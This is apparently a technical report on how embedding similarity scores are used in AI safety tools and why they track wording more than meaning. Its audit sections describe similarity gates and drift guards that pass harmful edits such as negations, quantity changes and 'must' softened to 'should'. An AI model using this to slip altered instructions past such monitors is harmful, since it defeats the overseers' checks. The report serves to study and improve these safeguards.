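# Embedding similarity as a measure of meaning in AI safety tools

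## What an embedding similarity score is and what safety tools ask of it

A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model called an encoder assigns to a piece of text. The encoder gives nearby vectors to texts it treats as related, and a similarity score measures how close two vectors are. Search and recommendation systems rely on this score. AI safety tools also use it to compare incoming prompts with known harmful ones, remove repeated items from tests, look for benchmark questions in training data, sort harms into groups, reward models during training, and check answers against their sources. Each tool assumes that closeness between vectors indicates a particular relation between the texts. Whether it does depends on how the encoder was trained and which relation the tool needs.

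### From text to vector

*Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a current Google encoder works. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, then computes a vector for each token that takes account of the tokens around it, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". The encoder averages the token vectors into one, a step called pooling, and a final layer converts the average to 3,072 numbers, whether the text is a short question or a full page. Pooling methods vary, and the encoder in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes the vector at an end marker that the software adds to the text, instead of averaging.

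The raw internal vectors of a language model make poor embeddings. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) averaged the output vectors of BERT, an early Google language model, and compared the similarity scores with human ratings on seven sets of sentence pairs. The rank correlation averaged 0.55, lower than the 0.61 from an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Further training on labelled sentence pairs raised the correlation to 0.75.

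### Training decides what counts as similar

That further training is usually contrastive. Each training example contains a text, a "positive" that developers want near it, and at least one "negative" that they want further away. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) gives the simplest version. For a text s, a positive p and a negative n, training adjusts the encoder to reduce this loss, where cos is the similarity score defined in the next part:

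loss = −log [ e^cos(s,p) / ( e^cos(s,p) + e^cos(s,n) ) ]

If the text scores 0.5 with both, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the positive up to 0.9 and the negative down to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.37. In practice developers use many negatives at once, mostly taken from other examples in the same batch. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian models, describes training with 47 such negatives for each positive pair.

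Developers define similarity when they choose the training pairs, since the formula doesn't define it. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy* (2025) identifies this choice as what distinguishes contrastive methods from one another. Reimers and Gurevych trained one design on several kinds of data. In a set of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, two sentences counted as similar only if they made the same claim for the same reason. In a set drawn from Wikipedia, they counted as similar if they came from the same section of an article. A sentence about a broadcaster joining a BBC drama company in 1988 therefore had to lie close to one about her gaining media attention in 2012, though the two report different events and share little except their subject.

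Training pairs can make an encoder rely more or less on shared vocabulary. Many of the 1.2 million positive pairs used in *Neurograf v1* share much of their wording because a language model generated both texts from one topic. An encoder can learn to match such pairs largely by topic and vocabulary. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) takes the opposite approach, using negatives that repeat most of a sentence's words but contradict it. Zhang and colleagues let the user change the criterion for similarity by placing an instruction that states the task before the query. The encoder then produces different vectors for the same query under different instructions.

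In *Position*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual training sets reward topical relevance and literal equivalence, and leave out what a speaker implies or intends. They tested encoders on seven datasets covering implied meaning, attitude and social bias. A baseline that only counts tokens averaged 62.2% accuracy, and the best encoder averaged 75.2%. They call the gains over the baseline marginal, which is fair for the smaller encoders, which gained 3 to 8 points, but less so for those built on large language models, which gained 11 to 13.

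### The cosine formula

The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a,b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers of the two vectors and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, and a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For a = (1, 3) and b = (−1, 3), the dot product is −1 + 9 = 8, each length is √10, and the cosine is 8/10 = 0.8. Replacing a with (2, 6) leaves the score at 0.8, because doubling a vector changes its length but not its direction. The vectors (1, 3) and (3, −1) are at right angles and score 0.

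Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) explain in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that practitioners commonly ignore the length of embedding vectors because they assume direction matters more. They also prove that cosines are arbitrary in some simple linear models, because rescaling the dimensions can change the cosines without changing any of the model's predictions. One remedy they suggest is to train on the cosine itself, as the Gemini and Qwen3 encoders do. Training this way does not make scores comparable across encoders, so a cutoff chosen for one may not suit another.

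### Comparing, searching and clustering

Safety tools use the score in three ways. The simplest is to compare two texts and act if their cosine similarity passes a cutoff. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) calls these checks gates and lists the default cutoffs in popular software packages. A LangChain filter discards a document as redundant at 0.95, and a LlamaIndex evaluator accepts an answer as correct at 0.8.

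Nearest-neighbour search looks for the stored texts closest to a new one. *The Faiss library* (2024) documents a widely used toolkit for this, which keeps the stored vectors in an index. Given a query vector, it returns either a chosen number of neighbours or every vector within a chosen distance. Comparing the query with every stored vector gives the exact answer but is too slow for very large collections. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, explains the approximate methods used instead. One method sorts the stored vectors into buckets beforehand and searches only the buckets nearest the query. This is much faster but occasionally misses the true nearest neighbour, so a safety tool can miss a match even when the embedding is good.

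Clustering divides a whole collection of texts into groups with nearby vectors. In k-means, a standard method, the analyst chooses the number of groups and the algorithm places that many centres among the vectors. It assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Every text ends up in a group, even if it fits none of them well. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) used k-means in *Class-RAG* to build a library of examples for content moderation at Meta. For each concept, they sorted the safe prompts into seven clusters, kept the central prompt of each, and did the same with the unsafe prompts.

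All three operations are attractive because most of the computation happens only once per text. A model that reads two texts together has to run again for every pair, and 10,000 sentences form 49,995,000 pairs. Reimers and Gurevych reported that this would take about 65 hours on one graphics processor, while encoding the 10,000 sentences separately took about 5 seconds and computing the cosines about a hundredth of a second. The method is also fast enough for training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, embedded 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight processors, then compared every piece with every benchmark question. But the method is less accurate than reading the two texts together, because the encoder produces each vector without access to the other text. It therefore cannot match the two word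 by word, as a cross-encoder or a language model acting as judge can.

### Four relations that one score can stand for

Two texts can share wording, topic, meaning or intent. The table compares the request "Open the window", said by someone in a hot room, with four others.

| Second text | Wording | Topic | Meaning | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Open the window", typed to a colleague who cannot find a program on the screen | same | different | different | different |
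| "Double glazing keeps a house warm in winter" | different | same | different | different |
| "Unlatch that pane and push it outwards", said by someone who wants to hear a band in the street | different | same | same | different |
| "Switch on a fan", said in the hot room | different | different | different | same |

Lexical overlap, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined, is 1 in the first row and 0 in the others. Meaning is the only relation that can't be fully separated from the others, because two texts that say the same thing also share a topic.

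An encoder receives only the words. It must give the pair in the first row a cosine of 1, because identical input produces identical vectors, and it has no access to the speaker's purpose in the third row. This problem is common in commercial systems. *From High Recall to High Utility* (2026) gives the example of customers who ask to "improve visibility", which may refer to application performance, threat detection or compliance. The system it describes can add the product or topic to such short phrases before embedding them.

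Topic and meaning are harder to separate because the standard scale for sentence similarity combines them in a single score. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes this scale, which human raters use, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Texts on different topics score 0, texts on the same topic that are not equivalent score 0.2, and completely equivalent texts score 1. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" have no obvious place on this scale because they share a topic and nearly all their words but contradict each other.

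Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, use the cosine formula to show how topic can dominate a similarity score. They split each embedding into a part for the property of interest and a part for everything else, such as topic and style. The dot product is then the sum of two dot products, one for each part, and if the second part is much longer, it determines the score. For example, if the first number in the earlier vectors (1, 3) and (−1, 3) encodes what a text claims and the second encodes its topic, the two texts make opposite claims but still score 0.8. Real embeddings do not separate claim from topic this cleanly, which makes the influence of topic harder to remove.

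The score can still be a useful guide to meaning. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), evaluators rated how similar passages were in meaning and, separately, how much their topics overlapped. Embedding distance was strongly associated with the meaning ratings. But passages that agree in meaning usually also agree in topic, so a strong association across a whole collection doesn't show how the score behaves on pairs that agree in only one of the two.

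### What each use needs to know

The tools covered in this report need different relations, and few of them need closeness as such:

- A moderation filter has to establish whether a new prompt seeks the same harmful end as a stored example, whatever its wording or subject.
- Deduplication depends on whether one item can replace another without loss, which for a safety evaluation means that both test the same behaviour.
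- A contamination search has to find training items that teach a model to solve a test item; Spiesberger and colleagues count a pair only if learning to solve the one suffices to solve the other.
- Clustering is informative if the members of a group share the property that the analyst names the group after, for instance a kind of harm and not merely a subject.
- Reward shaping, which gives a model credit during training for approaching a reference text, requires that a closer output is also a better one.
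- Answer checking asks whether the source supports what the answer claims, a question for which Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a score based on the highest cosine between the answer and any of the retrieved documents.

### Measuring how often a tool is right

Suppose a deduplication tool scores nine pairs of test items. Four pairs are duplicates, with cosines of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. The other five pairs score 0.85, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. With a cutoff of 0.75, the tool flags three of the four duplicates, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five other pairs, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.55 flags all four duplicates but raises the false positive rate to 40%. Some researchers combine the two rates into balanced accuracy, the average of the share of duplicates flagged and the share of other pairs not flagged. At the cutoff of 0.75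 it is (75% + 80%)/2 = 77.5%, and guessing would give 50%.

AUROC evaluates the score without fixing a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has four real cases and five harmless ones, which makes 4 × 5 = 20 pairs to compare. The duplicates at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all five harmless cases, the one at 0.80 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank harmless cases above real ones. A high AUROC does not guarantee that a particular cutoff works, because the cutoff can be too high or too low even when the ranking is good.

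Whether both rates are good enough also depends on how common real cases are. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate a benchmark question in substance. Run on 10,000 items, a tool with the rates above would find three of the four duplicates and wrongly flag about 2,000 other items. To wrongly flag only ten, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

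## Whether the score follows meaning or wording

The instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" becomes dangerous if someone changes "withhold" to "administer". In an August 2026 audit, Frias ran such a pair through a drift guard, a similarity check that a production system used to test whether a rewritten instruction kept its original meaning. The two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. The guard raises an alarm only below 0.60, so it did not flag the change.

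### Reversals keep the words, restatements replace them

A writer can reverse an instruction by swapping or adding a word or two, but restating it in fresh words means replacing nearly all of them. "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" is reversed by "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness", and the two sentences share nine of their thirteen distinct words, a lexical overlap of 0.69. "Patients complaining of a tight chest must not receive the trial medication" gives the same order as the original but shares only "the" and "chest" with it, an overlap of 0.10. In the audit's test material, average overlap with the original was about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements. A score that falls whenever wording changes will therefore be higher for the reversal than for the restatement.

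Frias attributes this pattern to language, since speakers usually form a negative by modifying the affirmative sentence rather than composing a new one. Careful writers therefore reproduce it without noticing. The audit's first test set, written by hand, failed its own check because two groups of pairs that should have had matching overlap averaged 0.721 and 0.520.

### Measuring wording and decision separately

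To separate the two influences, the audit used a two-by-two design. Each original text has four variants, which either keep or reverse its decision and share either many or few of its words. For the trial instruction, the four could look like this:

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Withhold the study drug from every participant who reports chest tightness" | "Patients complaining of a tight chest must not receive the trial medication" |
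| Opposite decision | "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness" | "Patients complaining of a tight chest should get their trial medication as planned" |

One task was to decide whether two hypotheses are distinct, and the other was to decide whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task had ten originals, for 80 pairs in all. The construction procedure matched the overlap of same-decision and opposite-decision variants without using any encoder. Frias then scored the pairs with nine configurations of seven encoders, including the exact one the drift guard uses.

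All nine configurations almost perfectly separated pairs with many shared words from pairs with few, with an AUROC between 0.975 and 1.000. With word overlap held constant, the AUROC for separating same from opposite decisions ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with a median of 0.740 on one task and 0.728 on the other. The guard's own configuration scored 0.535 and 0.440, which is no better than guessing.

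The near-perfect result for wording is partly due to the design, because the two levels of lexical overlap were about 0.65 apart. When Frias compared pairs whose overlap differed by only 0.08 to 0.16, the median AUROC for wording fell to 0.72 on one task and 0.74 on the other, almost the same as the medians for the decision. For a typical encoder in the audit, a difference of about 0.1 in overlap was therefore about as easy to detect as a complete reversal of the instruction.

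Some encoders did much better than the median. The most important comparison for a gate is between a reversal and a paraphrase that each share about 72% of their words with the original. On this comparison, two open encoders, BGE and mxbai, scored 0.900 and 0.895 on the first task and 0.790 and 0.820 on the second. Some embeddings therefore contain decision information, and the choice of encoder matters a great deal.

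### How a natural test set exaggerates the problem

Test pairs written in the ordinary way fall into only two of the four cells, reversals that share most of their words and agreements that share few. Frias simulated such a test by taking only those two cells from the balanced set. AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every agreement, and it never exceeded 0.04. An evaluator with only these numbers would conclude that the encoders rank meaning backwards, but some of the same encoders reach 0.8 on the balanced set.

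The audit nearly included a claim with this flaw. In an early comparison, restatements moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversals did in all 180 cases. But the restatements shared far less wording with the originals than the reversals did, and after a review Frias withdrew the claim that encoders are inherently blind to reversals. When the overlap in wording was held constant, reversals moved the embedding further than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons.

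Both kinds of test are useful, but for different purposes. The balanced test measures what an encoder can distinguish. The natural test is closer to what a deployed gate receives, because wording and meaning tend to change together in real edits. An encoder can therefore pass the balanced test and still fail in use.

### The deployed guard

Frias tested the drift guard on 56 changes that broke the meaning of an instruction. Twenty-six came from an existing collection, and 30 were written in a separate session without access to the code or the earlier texts. The guard caught none of them because their cosine similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, all above the cutoff of 0.60.

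A higher cutoff would not have helped much. The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites in the two collections, and their cosines (0.869 to 0.993) fell within the range of those for the harmful changes. Even with the cutoff chosen on the test data, balanced accuracy was at most 0.58.

The guard was weakest on changes that are easy to overlook. The table gives its AUROC for telling each type of harmful change from faithful rewrites:

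| Type of change | Existing collection | Separate session |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation softened, such as "must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

These collections did not control for lexical overlap, so the figures partly reflect how small each edit is. Changing "must" to "should" alters one word, fewer than almost any rewrite that keeps the meaning. This helps explain the result but doesn't make the guard any safer, because the edits made to instructions in practice aren't controlled for overlap either.

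The audit found similar behaviour in the software packages whose default cutoffs are listed in the previous section. Depending on the encoder, the LlamaIndex evaluator accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, and in 20% to 90% of cases the LangChain filter discarded a document that disagreed with the one it kept. Across five cutoffs in use, nine configurations and two tasks, the median balanced accuracy was 0.525 and the best was 0.700. Frias also read four components' test suites and found no pair of texts that shared their wording but stated different decisions, so developers could not have discovered the problem by running those suites.

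### Repairs that did not carry over

Frias set a standard of success in advance, tested two obvious repairs, and compared them with an earlier result for a third. Each repair was tested on the guard's two collections of harmful changes and faithful rewrites. In every test, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The simplest repair was to replace the guard's encoder with mxbai, one of the two best encoders in the balanced test. It scored 0.485 on the existing collection and 0.433 on the separately written one, so its better separation at equal overlap did not help when overlap was unequal.

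A more promising repair gave the gate both the cosine and the lexical overlap, so that a formula fitted on the balanced pairs could correct for shared wording. It scored 0.750 on the existing collection, and a team that tested only on its own texts would have adopted it. Frias had predicted that it would also pass on the separate collection, where the standard was 0.70, but it scored 0.533. In the existing collection, faithful rewrites had an overlap of 0.11 to 0.50 with their originals, mostly lower than that of the harmful changes. In the separate collection, their overlap ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. The correction depended on a relation between wording and meaning that changed with the writing session.

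The earlier result came from a cross-encoder trained for natural language inference, which judges whether one text entails or contradicts another. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the existing collection and 0.533 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71) on the other. The interval is wide enough that the model may still be useful, but the result does not justify installing it as a replacement.

The audit is small, with ten pairs in each cell. One annotator labelled everything, and one model under one operator generated the texts, which were mostly short software and clinical instructions. Most of the confidence intervals for individual configurations include 0.5. Only one deployed system received a full audit, and language-model agents, not independent people, carried out the adversarial review. The exact rates could easily differ elsewhere. The general pattern is better supported, because several groups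 with larger samples and other methods have also found it.

### Negations and antonyms

Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, used a tool to add a simple negation to the first sentence of each, and tested whether encoders placed the original sentence closer to its partner or to its negation. When raters had judged the partners very dissimilar, below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases, which is reasonable because the negation at least keeps the topic. At ratings of 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was still closer in 51.57% of cases. The partner was usually closer only when the pair was rated above 0.8, and even then in only 77.25% of cases.

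One of those highly rated pairs is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Raters gave it 0.96. Of the nine encoders that Cao lists for this example, eight scored the negated original higher than the paraphrase, for instance 0.94 against 0.82, and the ninth scored both at 0.95.

The changes that Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, made to sentences were more varied. Their software converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters one element of the graph, and generates a new sentence from the result. They then tested 29 encoders on about 13,000 sets of three: a sentence, a true paraphrase, and an altered version. The encoders placed the altered version at least as close as the paraphrase in these shares of cases:

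| Alteration | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Word replaced by its antonym | 31.0% |
| Negation added | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped | 20.8% |
| Detail left out | 10.3% |
| Word replaced by a broader term | 8.7% |

The results in the last two rows look better than they should because Li and colleagues kept only altered sentences that an inference model classified as contradictory with more than 90% confidence. This filter excluded most harmless omissions and mild generalisations from the test.

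The paraphrases came from two sources. In one, they kept most of the original's words, with an average word similarity of 0.9. In the other, ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, and the average was 0.4. The same kinds of alteration were much harder to detect when the paraphrases shared fewer words with the original. The best encoder's combined score fell from 0.95 on the first source to 0.80 on the second. LaBSE, a multilingual encoder that had the highest score on the first source, fell from 0.97 to 0.54.

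*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) measured how far different edits to a sentence rotate its embedding. The researchers gave a language model 1,200 words to write sentences around, then compared each sentence with its edited versions. The table gives the average angle between the original and edited embeddings for Sentence-BERT and for SimCSE, another contrastively trained encoder. An angle of 20° corresponds to a cosine of 0.94, and 40° to 0.77.

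| Edit | Sentence-BERT | SimCSE |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 18.1° | 9.4° |
| Some or all words shuffled | 19.5° | 15.0° |
| Active voice changed to passive | 25.1° | 15.5° |
| One word replaced by an antonym | 27.2° | 21.0° |
| Negation added | 38.5° | 26.8° |
| Whole sentence paraphrased | 42.6° | 26.2° |

Replacing a word with an antonym changes the embedding's direction more than replacing it with a synonym. This agrees with the balanced half of the Frias audit, in that the score responds to meaning when edits are the same size. But a faithful paraphrase changes the direction about as much as a negation does, or more, so a gate that accepts the average paraphrase will also accept the average negation.

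Long texts add to the difficulty, because a single word is a smaller part of them. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about grants that includes the phrase "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. The scores follow the number of words added, which is two for the harmless edit and one for the reversal.

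Encoders can still represent negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined encoders that embed images and captions in the same space, and subtracted the vector for each concept from the vector for "not" followed by that concept. The differences were about 31% as long as an embedding and pointed in similar directions across concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. Even a consistent shift like this can have little effect on the ordinary cosine between two texts, because the texts share so much else. Developers can retrain an encoder to give this shift more weight.

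### Hedges, numbers and roles

Hedging changes how strongly a text commits to a claim. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* uses MPNet, a popular encoder, to compare "Global warming is real" with three other sentences. The contradiction, "Global warming is a hoax", scored highest, at 0.81. "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78, and a sentence saying that there was not enough evidence for the claim scored 0.72.

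A larger test in the same paper used biomedical statements that people had edited to negate them, to say that no evidence supported them, or to change their certainty. MPNet should have scored the statements that remained affirmative highest and the negated ones lowest, but the rank correlation between its scores and that order was only 0.16. Together with the Frias result for softened obligations, this makes modality one of the weakest documented areas for embedding similarity. Modality matters in safety rules because "must" and "should" often distinguish a prohibition from advice.

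*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether embeddings capture numbers, using 1,000 financial questions with two answers each, identical except for one figure. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer might give an investor's stake as 20% and the other as 5%. An encoder passes if it places the correct answer closer to the question. Thirteen encoders passed 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%, and older designs 51%.

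The format of the number made a large difference. On four-digit whole numbers the average was exactly 50%. On decimals such as 0.8, NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2 reached 74.2%, the highest result in the test. The task is harder than detecting that a number has changed, since the embeddings have to reflect that 20% meets the condition "over 15%". A failure shows that closeness doesn't track whether a figure meets a condition, though the two answers may still have different embeddings. A tool that checks whether a dose or a limit is safe depends on that kind of comparison.

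Swapping the roles in a sentence changes who does what but keeps every word. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with a passive version that means the same, "the author was saved by the lawyer", and a swapped version, "the author saved the lawyer". In all four language models it examined, the swapped sentence was closer to the original than the passive was. The 117 people whose ratings it analysed judged the passive more similar. They found the swapped sentence no more similar to the original than a swapped version that also changed the voice and used synonyms for the main words.

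Denning and colleagues used the raw internal vectors of models trained only to predict words, which make poor embeddings, as the previous section explained. Encoders trained for similarity do better, and the 20.8% error rate in the *Sentence Smith* test is a fairer guide to them. Word order has only a weak influence on some of these encoders. Mahajan and colleagues found that shuffling a sentence's words changed its Sentence-BERT embedding less than rewriting it from active to passive did, even though shuffling can destroy the meaning and the passive preserves it.

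### Agreement with human ratings

On standard benchmarks, encoders agree closely with people. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) tested 26 encoders on ten collections of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. The best encoder had an average rank correlation of 0.888 with those ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model that read both sentences and rated them directly, reached 0.885. On four tasks requiring a yes-or-no decision about a pair, such as whether two questions are duplicates, the best encoder scored 87.1 out of 100 and Gemini 83.2. The encoders had an advantage on those tasks because the evaluation chose their similarity cutoffs afterwards, on the test set, whereas a deployed gate has to fix its cutoff beforehand.

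An encoder can agree closely with similarity ratings and still miss reversals of meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports that MPNet scores 0.80 on similarity ratings. The paper also tests MPNet on a search benchmark built from pairs of contrasting queries, many of which differ by a negation. An encoder succeeds on a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random ranking would succeed 25% of the time. MPNet succeeded 8.1% of the time. One would expect a result this far below chance from an encoder that largely ignores the contrast, because it would rank the same document first for both queries and get one of them wrong.

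The ratings benchmarks rarely expose this weakness, because an encoder can put most of a collection in order by recognising topics and shared details. Cao found that cosines rose steadily with human ratings for every encoder tested, including those that placed negated sentences too close. Benchmark rank is therefore a poor way to choose an encoder for a gate. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.54 between encoders' rankings on a leading general benchmark and their rankings on altered sentences. Of the encoders they tested, the one that ranked highest on the general benchmark finished in the lower half on altered sentences.

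Rewording without a change of meaning causes a smaller but persistent error. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, had a language model paraphrase, shorten, expand or translate the texts in 19 English datasets. Human raters gave the rewrites an average of 4.09 out of 5 for carrying out the change while preserving the meaning. Eleven encoders lost 8.4 points on average, or 4.6 excluding translations. The distance an embedding moved correlated only weakly with how faithful people judged the rewrite to be (a rank correlation of about −0.2 for most kinds of rewriting). Larger encoders scored higher overall, but the gap between scores on original and rewritten texts usually stayed near five points. Encoders keep most of their benchmark performance after rewording, so this error matters mainly to a gate that has to tell a faithful rewrite from a small harmful edit.

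The evidence supports using the score to detect differences of topic and large differences in content within a topic. The score detects negations, antonyms and swapped roles inconsistently, with errors in anywhere from about one comparison in ten to nearly all of them, depending on the encoder and on how much wording the honest alternative shares. Much of this evidence comes from small encoders. Those in Cao's test had at most 560 million parameters, while most of today's leading encoders have several billion, so the best current models may make fewer errors. No result here shows an encoder that reliably detects changed quantities or softened obligations, so a high cosine between two similarly worded texts is weak evidence that they agree on these points.

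## Why a cutoff chosen in one setting fails in another

A cutoff depends on the value of a similarity score, but most benchmarks test only whether an encoder's scores put pairs in the right order. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, examined both the order and the values for six popular encoders, using 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. All six ordered the pairs about equally well. But the pairs with a cosine near 0.8 under one encoder had an average human rating of 0.763 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those near 0.8 under another averaged 0.189.

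The table shows the effect of accepting every pair with a cosine of at least 0.8. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher.

| Encoder | Rank correlation with human ratings | Pairs accepted | Accepted pairs that people also rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| BGE-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
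| E5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| GTE-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

E5-base ordered the pairs best and all-mpnet worst. A developer who switched from all-mpnet to E5-base for that reason but kept the same cutoff would turn a strict filter into one that accepts more than four in five pairs. This probably explains part of the wide variation Frias found when testing the same default cutoffs with different encoders.

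### Changing the cosine without changing the model

The rescaling proof by Steck and colleagues, from the first section, concerns recommendation models. Such a model gives every user and item a vector, and predicts how much a user will like an item from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 3 gives (3, 1) and (3, −1). The dot product is now 9 − 1 = 8 and each length is √10, so the cosine is 8/10 = 0.8.

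The model's predictions stay the same if it divides the first number of every user's vector by 3 and multiplies the first number of every item's vector by 3. Suppose a user is at (3, 1) and two items are at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The user scores 3 + 1 = 4 with the first item and 3 − 1 = 2 with the second. After the change, the user is at (1, 1), the items are at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the scores are still 4 and 2. Both versions fit the data equally well, but the items are unrelated in the first, with a cosine similarity of 0, and very similar in the second, with a cosine similarity of 0.8.

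Whether training permits this rescaling depends on how it penalizes large numbers. One common penalty applies only to the combined result of the two sets of vectors, so every such rescaling is equally good. In an extreme case, one of them makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Another common penalty applies to each set separately and leaves a single solution, apart from rotations, which do not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks, which their proof does not cover.

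*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the proof but rejects a general warning against cosines. Contrastive text encoders usually scale their vectors to length 1 before computing the training loss, so the loss depends directly on the cosines. A rescaling that changed the cosines would usually change the loss too. Scaling the vectors to length 1 only after training does not help, because it leaves the cosines unchanged. In the example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8 both before and after scaling.

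### Why unrelated texts can score high

Training on cosines prevents arbitrary stretching, but it doesn't fix the level of the scores. The contrastive loss from the first section can also be written as:

loss = log [ 1 + e^−(cos(s,p) − cos(s,n)) ]

The loss depends only on the gap between the positive and negative scores, so scores of 0.95 and 0.15 give the same loss as the 0.9 and 0.1 in the earlier example.

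Developers usually divide the cosines by a small number, called the temperature, before computing the loss. According to Tacheny, the temperature for E5 was 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 increases the gap between a positive at 0.85 and a negative at 0.80 from 0.05 to 5, so the loss is only 0.007. Pushing the negative lower would barely reduce the loss further. This helps explain why E5 gives such high scores to pairs that people consider barely related.

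Many encoders crowd all texts into a narrow region, a property known as anisotropy, so even unrelated texts can have high cosines. If embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, unrelated texts would have cosines near 0, typically deviating by about 1/√768, or 0.04, with 768 dimensions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured anisotropy in 19 encoders. The most extreme was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model not trained for similarity. One of its 768 coordinates held 41% of the variation between texts, and two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996, so a cutoff of 0.8 would accept nearly every pair.

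This crowding also makes the ranking of the scores less accurate. Across several similarity tasks, the average rank correlation with the correct answers was 0.324 for the nine encoders whose variation was concentrated in a few directions and 0.602 for the ten others. Removing the ten dominant directions raised the nine encoders' average to 0.417. Removing ten random directions barely affected the gap between cosine and more robust measures, which suggests that the dominant directions were responsible for the gap.

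Most encoders trained for similarity were in the better group, including E5-large, a larger version of the E5-base model in the table. This is compatible with Tacheny's results because Parupudi's measure captures how texts vary around their average, and so ignores any component that all embeddings share. A large shared component raises every cosine but can leave the order mostly intact. A developer can therefore trust such an encoder to rank pairs without knowing what a score of 0.8 means.

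The level of similarity can also depend on how common a word is. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared BERT's vectors for the same word in two sentences, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They tuned a cutoff for deciding whether the word had the same meaning in both, and arrived at 0.8. For the most frequent words, people judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, but only 25% passed the cutoff. Within a single language and model, then, a cutoff can be too strict for common words and about right for rarer ones. The study tested single words in an old model, so the effect may differ in size for whole texts in current encoders.

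### Texts that are close to everything

Some texts, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of an unusually large number of others. According to *HypRAG* (2026), hubs arise because a document near the centre of the collection is fairly close to everything, so a search returns it whatever the query. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that the imbalance between hubs and other texts grows with the number of dimensions.

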